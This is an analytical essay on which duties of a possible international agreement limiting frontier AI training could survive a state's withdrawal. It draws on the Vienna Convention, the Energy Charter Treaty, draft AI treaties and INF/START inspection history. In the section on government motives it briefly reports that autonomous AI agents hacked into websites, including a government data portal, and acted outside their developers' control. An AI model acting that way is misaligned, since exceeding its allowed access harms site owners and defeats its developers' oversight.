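# Which obligations of an international AI agreement could survive a state's withdrawal

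## What ends when a state leaves a treaty, and what a survival clause changes

A survival clause is a treaty provision that keeps specified duties binding on a state for a time after its withdrawal takes effect. Investment treaties often contain one. Researchers have drafted agreements that would limit how states develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and these could include a survival clause too. A state could leave such an agreement with the chips, models and knowledge it had built up as a member. Four duties could survive withdrawal: opening declared data centres to inspection, respecting limits on models trained during membership, keeping the records of that training, and giving access to verifiers (the inspectors, technicians or bodies entitled to check compliance). No agreement limiting AI development is in force, so any account of how a survival clause would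 work in one is either a proposal or an inference from other kinds of treaty.

### The default rule

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides rules for leaving a treaty that has none of its own. Under Article 70, termination releases the parties from any obligation to perform the treaty further, but it does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that had already arisen from carrying it out. The same rules apply when a single state withdraws from a multilateral treaty, from the date its withdrawal takes effect.

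Both rules are only defaults. Article 70 begins "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and a survival clause is one such provision. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties*, a survey of the law of exit, treats the phrase as an invitation to contract around the default and cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under Article 317(2) of that convention, a state that denounces (withdraws from) it still owes the financial and contractual obligations that accrued while it was a party. This clause is modest because it covers only obligations that already existed on the day of exit. Nothing in Article 70 stops negotiators from going further and requiring new performance from a state that has left.

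Even without a survival clause, Article 43 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that leaves a treaty to keep meeting any obligation in it that also binds the state under other international law, chiefly custom. This rule helps little with AI because no settled body of custom governs how states train models. A duty on a state that has withdrawn or given notice of withdrawal would therefore have to come from the text of the agreement.

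If an AI agreement did not mention withdrawal, Article 56 would apply. A state could then withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to leave, and it would have to give twelve months' notice. Humphrey Waldock, who drafted a version of the rules for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, wanted to list disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. The drafters disagreed over his list, and the compromise in Article 56 left such cases open to argument. Helfer cites a 2010 study of 142 treaties, which found that 60 per cent had an exit clause but more than half of the security agreements did not.

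Arms control treaties often have a withdrawal clause, which generally lets the departing state judge for itself whether the conditions for leaving are met. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, allowed either side to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. If an AI agreement used the same formula, the other parties would have no lawful way to keep a determined state in. The parties could still agree in advance how much notice a state must give and which duties continue after it leaves. Withdrawal is uncommon but does happen, and Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from 191 of 5,416 multilateral agreements.

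### Four periods that are easy to confuse

Suppose an AI agreement has a twelve-month notice period and a three-year survival clause, and a member announces on 1 January 2030 that it is leaving.

Through the whole of 2030 the state is in its notice period, the time between announcing withdrawal and its taking effect. It is still a full member, bound by every duty, including those that no survival clause mentions, and under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention it may revoke the notice. Notice periods of six or twelve months are the most common. Some treaties extend the notice period instead of making duties continue after it. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, a withdrawal announced during a war takes effect only once there is peace and protected persons have been released and repatriated. Until then the state keeps all the rights and duties of a party, whereas a survival clause binds a former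 party to some duties.

Suppose the state carried out a forbidden training run in June 2030. Its responsibility for that breach is an accrued obligation, meaning a duty or liability that arose from events during membership and that exit does not erase. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held that it could still hear complaints about acts before the effective date, even where the effects of those acts appeared only later. In Helfer's view, continuing duties during the notice period and lasting liability for past breaches together discourage a state from leaving in order to break a rule immediately afterward. They help less with detection. If the other members begin to suspect the June 2030 run in 2032, the departed state is still liable, but the default rule does not require it to let anyone in to look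 for evidence.

The survival clause fills that gap. When the withdrawal takes effect on 1 January 2031, the tail (the period during which a surviving duty still binds) begins. Until 1 January 2034, the leaver must do whatever the clause lists, such as opening a data centre to inspectors in 2033, but is free of the treaty's other obligations. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, notes that when the notice period expires, a state loses its membership of the institutions the treaty created, and its future obligations end. Unless the drafters provide otherwise, a leaver in its tail would therefore be answering to a body in which it no longer has a vote. Any state considering the agreement would want this settled before it signed.

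An inspection period that expires while the treaty remains in force is a different case, because no state has withdrawn. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, ended in 2001, though the ban itself lasted until 2019. The inspection period ran from the treaty's entry into force. The treaty is therefore a precedent for putting a time limit on access, but not for access to a state that has withdrawn.

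### The standard specimen: Article 47(3) of the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investment in energy and lets investors bring claims against states before arbitral tribunals. More than ten of its parties have left or announced that they will. A withdrawal takes effect one year after notice, or later if the state chooses, and Article 47(3) sets out which obligations continue after that.

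Under the survival clause, the treaty's provisions "shall continue to apply" to certain investments. The clause therefore covers a class of assets and does not prolong the state's membership in the treaty. According to *Model Inter Se Agreement to Neutralize the Survival Clause* (Schaugg and Nikièma, 2024), those investments keep the treaty's investment protections, including access to arbitration. Access to arbitration gives the clause much of its force, since it preserves a means of enforcing the surviving duty.

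The clause covers investments in the leaver's territory by investors from other parties, and investments by the leaver's own investors in the other parties' territories, if they were made before the date the withdrawal takes effect. A power station bought during the notice year is therefore covered. Protection lasts for 20 years from that date. If a withdrawal took effect on 1 January 2025, an investor who already owned a gas field could challenge a measure that the state adopted in 2040. Unlike an accrued obligation, the clause applies to conduct that takes place long after the state has left. Bilateral investment treaties commonly provide similar protection for ten, fifteen or twenty years, so 20 years is at the top of the usual range.

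A drafter of an AI agreement could borrow this structure: a closed class of objects, a fixed starting date, a stated term, and an enforcement procedure that lasts as long as the duty. Other features do not carry over, because a trained model, unlike a gas field, is a file that someone can send abroad in an afternoon. A gas field's owner also has a financial reason to sue, while no private claimant is ready to enforce the limits on a model's use.

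The parties can also undo a survival clause, in whole or in part. Schaugg and Nikièma, writing for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, propose that willing states switch off Article 47(3) of the Energy Charter Treaty between themselves. They rely on Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, which lets some parties to a multilateral treaty modify it between themselves. Several scholars dispute that this is possible here. Schaugg and Nikièma's argument depends on reading the Energy Charter Treaty as a set of bilateral obligations, so that a change between two states does not affect what a third is owed. They contrast it with disarmament treaties, in which the parties' obligations are interdependent. The obligations in an AI agreement would probably be interdependent too. If so, two states could not release each other from surviving duties without the other parties' consent,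 although all the parties acting together could end those duties.

Domestic law can also weaken a survival clause. In many countries private companies own the data centres, and a government needs legal authority to send inspectors into them. Helfer's 2019 chapter describes implementing statutes with a "self-destruct" clause, among them the American statute for the free trade agreement with South Korea, which lapses when the treaty ends. A similar statute for an AI agreement could expire on the day of withdrawal. The withdrawing state would then still owe access under international law, but its officials would no longer have the power to provide it. The agreement could prevent this by requiring each member to keep the necessary powers in force until its surviving obligations end, though no existing AI agreement has tested this approach.

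### How developers make frontier models, and what an agreement could regulate

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developer produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. A training run is the computation that sets the weights or substantially changes them later. It takes place on specialised chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

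A data centre with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. This assumes that each chip is capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that the site achieves 40 per cent of its theoretical speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The site then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and needs 2.5 million seconds. With 1,000 chips and the same assumptions, the run would take nearly eight years.

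This dependence on hardware is the main reason proposals for AI agreements focus on computation. Large sites are hard to hide and chips can be counted, so a member could report its sites as declared data centres and open them to checks. Once weights exist, they can't be monitored this way, because copying them takes almost no effort and running a model takes far less hardware than training it did. A limit stated in FLOP also soon becomes outdated because of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. In the last year of a tail, a run that stays under the limit may produce a stronger model than a forbidden run would have produced in the first year.

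Governments have several reasons to want limits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists the shared worries as attacks on infrastructure, help with building biological weapons, and AI agents that act outside their developers' control. The last had already happened by the time of the article. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

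### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about these risks, but so far to little that would bind either of them. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters then that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In mid-November VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that communication still ran largely through direct contact between senior officials.

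Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. In Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing, or of how they would apply to the two countries.

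US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific claim. He told CNBC that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This claim comes only from the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the meeting mentioned human control but no particular limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Volny.centrum.cz. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

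None of these steps, as publicly described, limits training runs or provides for inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two governments also still disagree about hardware. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

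The one binding treaty on AI that states have negotiated is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and sets no ceiling on training. Under Article 35, a party may denounce it at any time by notifying the organisation's Secretary General, and the exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. The article contains no survival clause. A state whose notice arrived on 10 January would leave on 1 May and would then owe only its accrued obligations and whatever other international law already required of it.

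## Choosing which duties can outlast membership

An agreement that capped AI training would contain dozens of duties. A survival clause that covered all of them would cancel the right to withdraw, so negotiators would have to choose which to include. One of the most detailed drafts they could draw on comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop progress toward artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor runs above 10²² FLOP, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. They would also move every cluster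 of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared data centres.

### Five questions to ask of each duty

Scher and colleagues do not sort these duties by whether they could outlast membership. The screening test below is a proposal, and negotiators could dispute its results. For each duty they would ask:

1. What harm does the duty prevent once the state has left? Some duties, such as paying into the agreement's budget, only help the members run it.
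2. Can other states observe compliance? If they can't, the duty restrains only those leavers that would have behaved well anyway.
3. Does it need the leaver's daily cooperation? A government that has fallen out with the other members can defeat such a duty just by being slow and unhelpful.
4. Does it protect something created during membership? A duty attached to particular sites, models or files covers a closed class, as the Energy Charter Treaty's survival clause does with investments.
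5. Would keeping it make the right to leave empty?

A duty should not survive withdrawal if it prevents no harm after exit, or if it would make the right to leave meaningless, whatever its other merits. The answers to the remaining questions mostly determine how narrowly to draft the duty. Duties that are easier to observe tend to require more cooperation from the state that has left. Inspectors see most when they are inside a data centre, but there they depend on guards, escorts and network staff. A promise not to run an old model requires no help from anyone, and for that reason outsiders can hardly tell whether the state is keeping it.

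### Why the training cap has to end

The cap on training size prevents more serious harm than any other duty in the agreement, which seems a strong reason to keep it after withdrawal, but it is also usually what a state wants to escape. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes what he considers a representative reason for leaving. A country outside the agreement, until then well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building the data centre. A member that withdraws in response probably wants to train a larger model than the cap allows. If the cap still binds that member, it has given up its vote without gaining the freedom it wanted, so in substance it has not left.

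The cap also depends on constant cooperation. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present and approve each run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it starts. A state that withdrew but stayed bound by that rule would need permission from governments whose agreement it had just rejected. The cap doesn't protect anything from the period of membership either, since it governs runs that nobody has yet planned. The other members keep only their claims over breaches from before the state withdrew.

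The ban on some research fails for similar reasons, and it would be harder for states to check. The MIRI draft restricts work on better training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient chips. It suggests verifying compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. All of these methods require the host government's cooperation.

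### Why four duties pass in part

Inspection of declared data centres can outlast membership mainly because inspectors only observe. A former member could train above the old cap while they watched, and the other states would have some warning. Warning probably becomes more valuable the longer an agreement has lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyses a pause between two leading AI powers, finds that computing power keeps growing even while both comply, so a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner. A state that left openly would also start with that larger stock of chips. However, inspection depends on the former member's cooperation. Article VII of the MIRI draft requires continuous on-site verification of chip use, which a former member is unlikely to tolerate for long. Periodic visits are more realistic. The duty should not extend to sites the state builds after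 exit, because they fall outside the closed class.

Limits on existing models apply to covered models, meaning those the state trained wholly or partly during membership. These limits need little cooperation and clearly protect something that dates from membership, but compliance is hard to observe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for models that predate their agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had openly released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that no one can stop people from using the released models, and their draft instead bans further training of them above 10²³ FLOP.

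Even that is hard to police at small scale. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s running efficiently would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. They would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks, and the owner would not have to declare a cluster that small. If the limit covered every derived model, meaning any model made from a covered one by further training, merging, or training on its outputs, it could in effect cap a departing state's training, because most of the state's later models might descend from something it had trained as a member.

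Record retention is the best candidate for a duty that outlasts membership. A training record is the saved evidence of how a developer trained a model: code, settings, data identifiers and intermediate copies of the weights. Keeping it requires little beyond storage. The duty matters because verifiers may have taken little evidence with them. The MIRI draft allows its technical body to request copies of a model, but inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the training facility. Much of the evidence about a suspicious run would therefore stay with the withdrawing state, which could delete it on the day it left. A hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint of a file that the state deposits early, would let verifiers detect later changes to the file but not recover it if the state destroyed it. A duty to keep records also does not give anyone the right to read them.

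Verifier access covers entry to the country, permission to bring equipment, and protection from arrest while working. Access alone prevents little harm, but without it the inspection duty is useless and nobody can examine the records. If a state refuses access, the refusal is immediately obvious. Access has to be narrower after withdrawal than during membership. The MIRI draft lets the coalition demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. If that power continued after withdrawal, a former member would have to open any building they suspected to states whose agreement it had left. Access limited to declared data centres and stored records is easier to defend.

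### Chips, incidents, informants and secrets

The remaining members can maintain most chip controls themselves by refusing to sell to the state that leaves. Article VI of the MIRI draft creates a presumption against any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might join, build up a supply chain, and then leave. Chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The draft therefore requires the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to consider the risk of withdrawal before approving a transfer of chipmaking equipment. The council may also limit annual chip production so that no member can stockpile chips for a rapid start after leaving. A narrow duty on the departing state not to pass on chips it received as a member could still be useful,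 but a ban on all its chip exports would go too far if it has a chip industry of its own.

A duty to report incidents, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control, places little burden on a state and leaves its right to withdraw intact, but other states would struggle to notice a breach because an unreported incident may never come to light. There is little reason to tie reporting to membership. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel without any treaty limiting training, and a similar arrangement could continue alongside an agreement that one of them had left.

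Whistleblower protection should survive for people who reported violations while the state was a member. If it lapsed at exit, an employee considering a report would have to guess whether the government might soon withdraw and then prosecute. Under the MIRI draft, members may not retaliate against informants and must offer them and their families asylum. After a withdrawal, the remaining members would still have to offer asylum, but an informant would have to get out of the country to use it. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves the rights of the parties to a treaty, but probably not those of private individuals, so the agreement should protect informants expressly.

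Confidentiality is different because the remaining members owe it to the state that leaves. By the time it withdraws, a state may have shown verifiers its training code, its data and the location of every large chip cluster. The duty to protect that information requires no effort from the departing state and should survive in full for as long as the secrets matter. It would also make the departing state's own surviving duties easier to accept. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body must guard members' secrets but must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China, and the draft permits attacks on a former member's AI hardware in some circumstances. A register of chips that a state supplied for inspection could therefore later serve as a list of targets. The draft has no rule on this use of the register, and few governments would join without one.

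| Duty | Harm it prevents after exit | Can others observe compliance? | Needs daily cooperation? | Protects something from membership? | Empties the right to leave? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training size | Training of more dangerous models | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Ends |
| Ban on some research | Cheaper routes to dangerous models | Poorly | Yes | No | Largely | Ends |
| Chip transfer controls | Spread of chips to other outside states | Partly | No | Only chips received as a member | Only if they cover all exports | Mostly end; limit on re-export could survive |
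| Data-centre inspection | Unnoticed preparation for a large run | Yes | Yes | Yes, for declared sites | No | Survives in part |
| Limits on existing models | Misuse or strengthening of covered models | Poorly | No | Yes | Only if they reach all derived models | Survive in part |
| Record retention | Loss of evidence about past breaches | Partly | No | Yes | No | Survives in part |
| Verifier access | Collapse of inspections and record checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if limited to declared sites and records | Only if it covers any site | Survives in part |
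| Incident notification | Late warning of accidents | Poorly | Occasionally | Only for covered models | No | Better in a separate arrangement |
| Whistleblower protection | Retaliation for earlier reports | Partly | Some | Yes, for earlier reports | No | Survives for earlier reports |
| Confidentiality owed to the leaver | Leaks of the leaver's secrets | Partly | No | Yes | No | Survives in full |

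### How existing drafts handle withdrawal

The MIRI draft is far stricter than this test would be. Article XV lets a member withdraw on the same "extraordinary events" terms as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, with 12 months' notice. During those months, the state must help the other members certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it withdraws. It must either move all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves or permanently disable them. Because the threshold for a large cluster is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, the state could keep little more computing hardware than a well-funded university laboratory has.

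After a state withdraws, other states may still take what the draft calls Protective Actions against it if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the other states must first try measures such as sanctions. Exposure to Protective Actions is not a surviving duty in the usual sense, because it requires nothing of the former member.

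Article XV does not require a state to keep accepting inspections after it withdraws. The omission makes sense if the state has really given up its chips, since inspectors would then have little to look at. But if it has hidden some, or leaves with its data centres still running, the other members have no right to enter and gather the evidence that Protective Actions require, so they would depend on satellites, spies and informants.

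Under the screening test, Article XV makes the right to withdraw meaningless because it keeps the training cap in force by physical means. Scher and colleagues would probably agree. They argue that a single superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and that the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal because one departure could set off others. A surviving cap will seem reasonable to readers who share that premise, but those who doubt it will see a state disarmed for using a right the treaty gave it. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, presents orderly withdrawal as one way the draft would avert military conflict.

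Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit measures "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record of withdrawal provisions". Their precedent for continued exposure after withdrawal is the UN Security Council's decision to sanction North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, although the country had already announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions rested on the Council's own powers under the UN Charter, so they only weakly support a treaty that would give its members a similar reach. They also did not stop the North Korean programme, as Scher and colleagues note. The paper mentions stronger options, including hardware locks that would let other states switch off a withdrawing state's chips, but leaves them out of the text.

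An earlier version of the article, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put a single international agency in charge of the disarming. The later version also involves the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and the article makes no exception for a council member that is leaving. A departing United States or China could apparently veto every proposed destination for its chips, which would leave permanent disabling as the only way to comply.

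Finke proposes a much lighter, five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, and Finke lists no duties that would continue afterward.

Finke derives the four-month notice period from construction times. In his scenario, an outside country has the chips and is starting to build, and members need to be free of the agreement soon enough to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, but developers had completed one frontier facility in about four, so he chose the shorter figure. Four months falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau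 studied in 2010. Finke notes that his reasoning would change if members could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, or if construction became faster.

The calculation covers notice only from the leaving state's side. The remaining states also need time to check what that state is taking with it, and the MIRI draft gives new members 120 days just to locate, register and consolidate their chips. With only four months' notice, more of the checking would happen after exit, which strengthens the case for a tail of continuing duties. A fixed term creates another problem, because a state that left in the fourth year with a three-year tail would still owe duties after the agreement had ended for everyone else, unless the tail expired with the agreement.

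Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and the disputes over withdrawals from later arms control treaties. The naval treaty is an imperfect example because it let a party end it, with two years' notice, after a minimum term of about 14 years. Even without the clause, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could qualify.

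The oldest of these drafts also requires little of a state that leaves. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit members from developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Article XIII lets a state withdraw by sending the UN Secretary-General a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, and no duty survives it. A state that gave notice on 1 January could train and use a model of any size from the start of July. A survival clause would have had little inspection to preserve, since members only promise to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators.

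### The sovereignty objection

Any surviving duty binds a state after it has decided that its supreme interests require it to withdraw. Foreign inspectors would enter some of its most sensitive buildings under an agreement it had rejected, and a government that foresaw this might never join. Finke expects this concern to be greater for AI than for most subjects, because a state's assessment of the risks and benefits is likely to change quickly. He also warns that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A member's secret violations could do more damage than withdrawing openly, because the other states would continue to trust it.

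The main reply to the charge that surviving duties are illegitimate is that the state consents to them when it joins. A government can read the survival clause before it ratifies, and accepting duties for a period after exit is as much an exercise of sovereignty as accepting them during membership. The parties to the Energy Charter Treaty accepted 20 years of such duties. The reply is a good one, but it does not show that governments would be willing to sign an AI agreement with a survival clause.

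Their willingness would depend largely on how dangerous they believed AI to be. Finke observes that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted an unprecedented degree of outside control over their nuclear facilities because they feared nuclear war. He assumes that states negotiating limits on AI would feel a comparable fear, but current diplomacy between Washington and Beijing shows little sign of it. A sceptical government would give up much less by accepting four limited duties than by surrendering its chips.

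Consent also covers only what the state agreed to. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can revise definitions and verification methods, and amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. A withdrawing state's surviving duties could therefore have grown since it signed. The clause could fix those duties as they stood on the day the state gave notice, so that the other members could not tighten them in response.

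## Time-limited access for verifiers under the INF and START treaties

Inspections and record checks both require verifiers to enter the country, and the most detailed rules for admitting them come from two missile treaties. The first, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987), set a different period for each obligation. From entry into force on 1 June 1988, the parties had three years to destroy the missiles and 13 years to inspect each other, while the ban on the missiles had no end date. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, so inspectors spent the last ten years checking that neither side was rebuilding them.

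### Thirteen years of inspection

An official of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States created to carry out the treaty, described five kinds of inspection in the National Academies Press' *Challenges for the 1990s*:

- Baseline inspections checked the numbers and locations each side had declared. They had to finish within 90 days of entry into force and covered 133 sites on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side.
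- Elimination inspections observed the destruction of missiles, launchers and related equipment.
- Close-out inspections confirmed that a base or support facility had stopped all work on the banned missiles. They took place within 60 days of the date set for its closure.
- Short-notice inspections returned to declared and formerly declared sites, up to a yearly quota.
- Continuous monitoring placed a resident team outside one missile plant in each country.

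Under the INF Treaty, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors named the site only after they had reached the country. The host then had nine hours to get them there, and they could stay for 24 hours, or up to 32 if the escorts agreed. Each side used all 60 of its inspections in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. In the last five years, the quota let the United States visit only about one in 13 of the original Soviet sites each year. The lower quota makes sense because the missiles were gone by then, and inspectors only had to catch any attempt to reopen an old base.

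Each resident team had up to 30 members. The American team lived at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles. The plant was still making a permitted missile with a stage that looked like one of the SS-20's. The Soviet team monitored a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Monitors could weigh and measure vehicles leaving the site, image the contents of large canisters, and look inside a canister eight times a year. After the second year, both sides would lose the right to monitor if neither assembled a missile with a stage resembling a banned missile's for 12 months in a row. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the agency's official history, notes that permanent monitoring could therefore have ended after three years. An AI agreement could include a similar condition, ending access to a declared data centre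 early once its owner had removed the chips.

The INF Treaty's missile ban continued after inspections ended on 31 May 2001. The parties still had to update their data every six months and not interfere with each other's satellite observation, and any of them could call a meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission. These measures proved a weak basis for settling a dispute. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. More years of inspection might not have helped, because the short-notice visits covered only listed sites and a state could have developed a new missile elsewhere. The parties could still watch for missile tests from space, but states could not monitor a limit on AI models that way.

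### Why the inspection totals conflict

Sources give three different pairs of figures for the number of INF inspections. At a ceremony in Moscow, Ambassador Stephen Steiner, the American representative on the Special Verification Commission, counted 540 by the United States and 311 by the other parties (U.S. Department of State, *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). Five days earlier, the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2001) had given 851 for the United States and 540 for the Soviet Union and its successors.

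The fact sheet is probably wrong. Steiner's two figures add up to 851, so the fact sheet seems to give the combined total as the American figure and the American figure as the other side's. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) then added 851 and 540 to reach 1,391, which would count the American inspections twice.

An earlier breakdown supports Steiner. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists the inspections up to June 1994 by type:

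| Type | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Subtotal | 459 | 275 |
| Continuous monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

After June 1994 each side still had 80 short-notice inspections to use. If the United States used them all and made no other visits, its subtotal would have reached 539, one fewer than Steiner's figure of 540. The other parties could have reached 355 by using all of theirs. Steiner's figure for them is 311, so they seem to have left about 44 unused.

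The third pair of figures comes from the Russian Foreign Ministry, which counted more than 770 American inspections and more than 440 at American sites. Ambassador Vasily Sidorov sent the ministry's statement to the Conference on Disarmament with his *Письмо постоянного представителя Российской Федерации от 15 июня 2001 года* (2001). A Russian general had given the same numbers a month earlier in Interfax-AVN's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001). Both figures are too high for visits alone and probably include some of the permanent monitoring. They can't follow the American agency's method, though, because the agency had already counted 554 for the Soviet and Russian side by 1994.

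The best official count of visits is therefore 540 and 311, excluding the resident teams. A treaty that gave verifiers a yearly quota of inspections for a period after a state's withdrawal would need to define what counts as an inspection. Otherwise the withdrawing state could count every change of staff at a monitored site against the quota.

### How the American monitors stayed at Votkinsk

When INF inspections ended, the American team at Votkinsk stayed because a second treaty also entitled it to be there. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 5 December 1994 for 15 years, and the parties could extend it by five years at a time. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, monitoring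 at Votkinsk under START began in January 1995, so both treaties covered the factory gate for more than six years.

START did not let the monitors take images through a missile's canister wall, which the INF Treaty had allowed, but it did let them record a unique identifier on each missile that left the plant. Monitoring also became one-sided. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* reported that the Russian team would leave Magna while the Americans remained in Votkinsk. START entitled Russia to monitor a different plant in Utah, but Russia never did, and the right lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile assembled there. The Americans stayed in Votkinsk until START expired in December 2009, more than 21 years after the first monitors arrived. The next treaty, New START, did not provide for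 permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk plant.

American monitors were stationed at a plant in Pavlograd, Ukraine, from January 1995 until that May, when they left by agreement. The plant remained open to inspection if suspicions arose. Verifiers' access after a state withdraws from an AI agreement could work the same way, with a resident team leaving early in exchange for a right to return.

Although the date for ending continuous monitoring was fixed, the parties still needed procedures for ending it. They signed an amendment containing these in December 2000, five and a half months before the deadline, according to the U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000). A withdrawing state and the remaining members may find it harder to agree on such procedures once they are in dispute, so an AI agreement should set them in advance.

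The INF and START treaties show that rival states will accept foreign inspectors on a fixed schedule, with fewer visits as time passes, but they don't show that a state will accept inspectors after withdrawing. The INF inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, was to "remain in force as long as the Treaty remains in force". Either side could leave the treaty with six months' notice, so if the Soviet Union had given notice in January 1990, the Americans' right to inspect would have ended that July, with 11 years of the 13-year inspection period left.

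Reciprocity also made INF access easier to accept, because each government that let inspectors in could send its own to the other side's bases. A state that withdrew from an AI agreement would have less reason to cooperate if it had to admit verifiers but could no longer send any. The agreement could let that state keep inspecting the remaining members' declared data centres for as long as it kept its own open to their verifiers. The other members might dislike giving a former partner that benefit, but it would give the state something to lose by expelling their verifiers.

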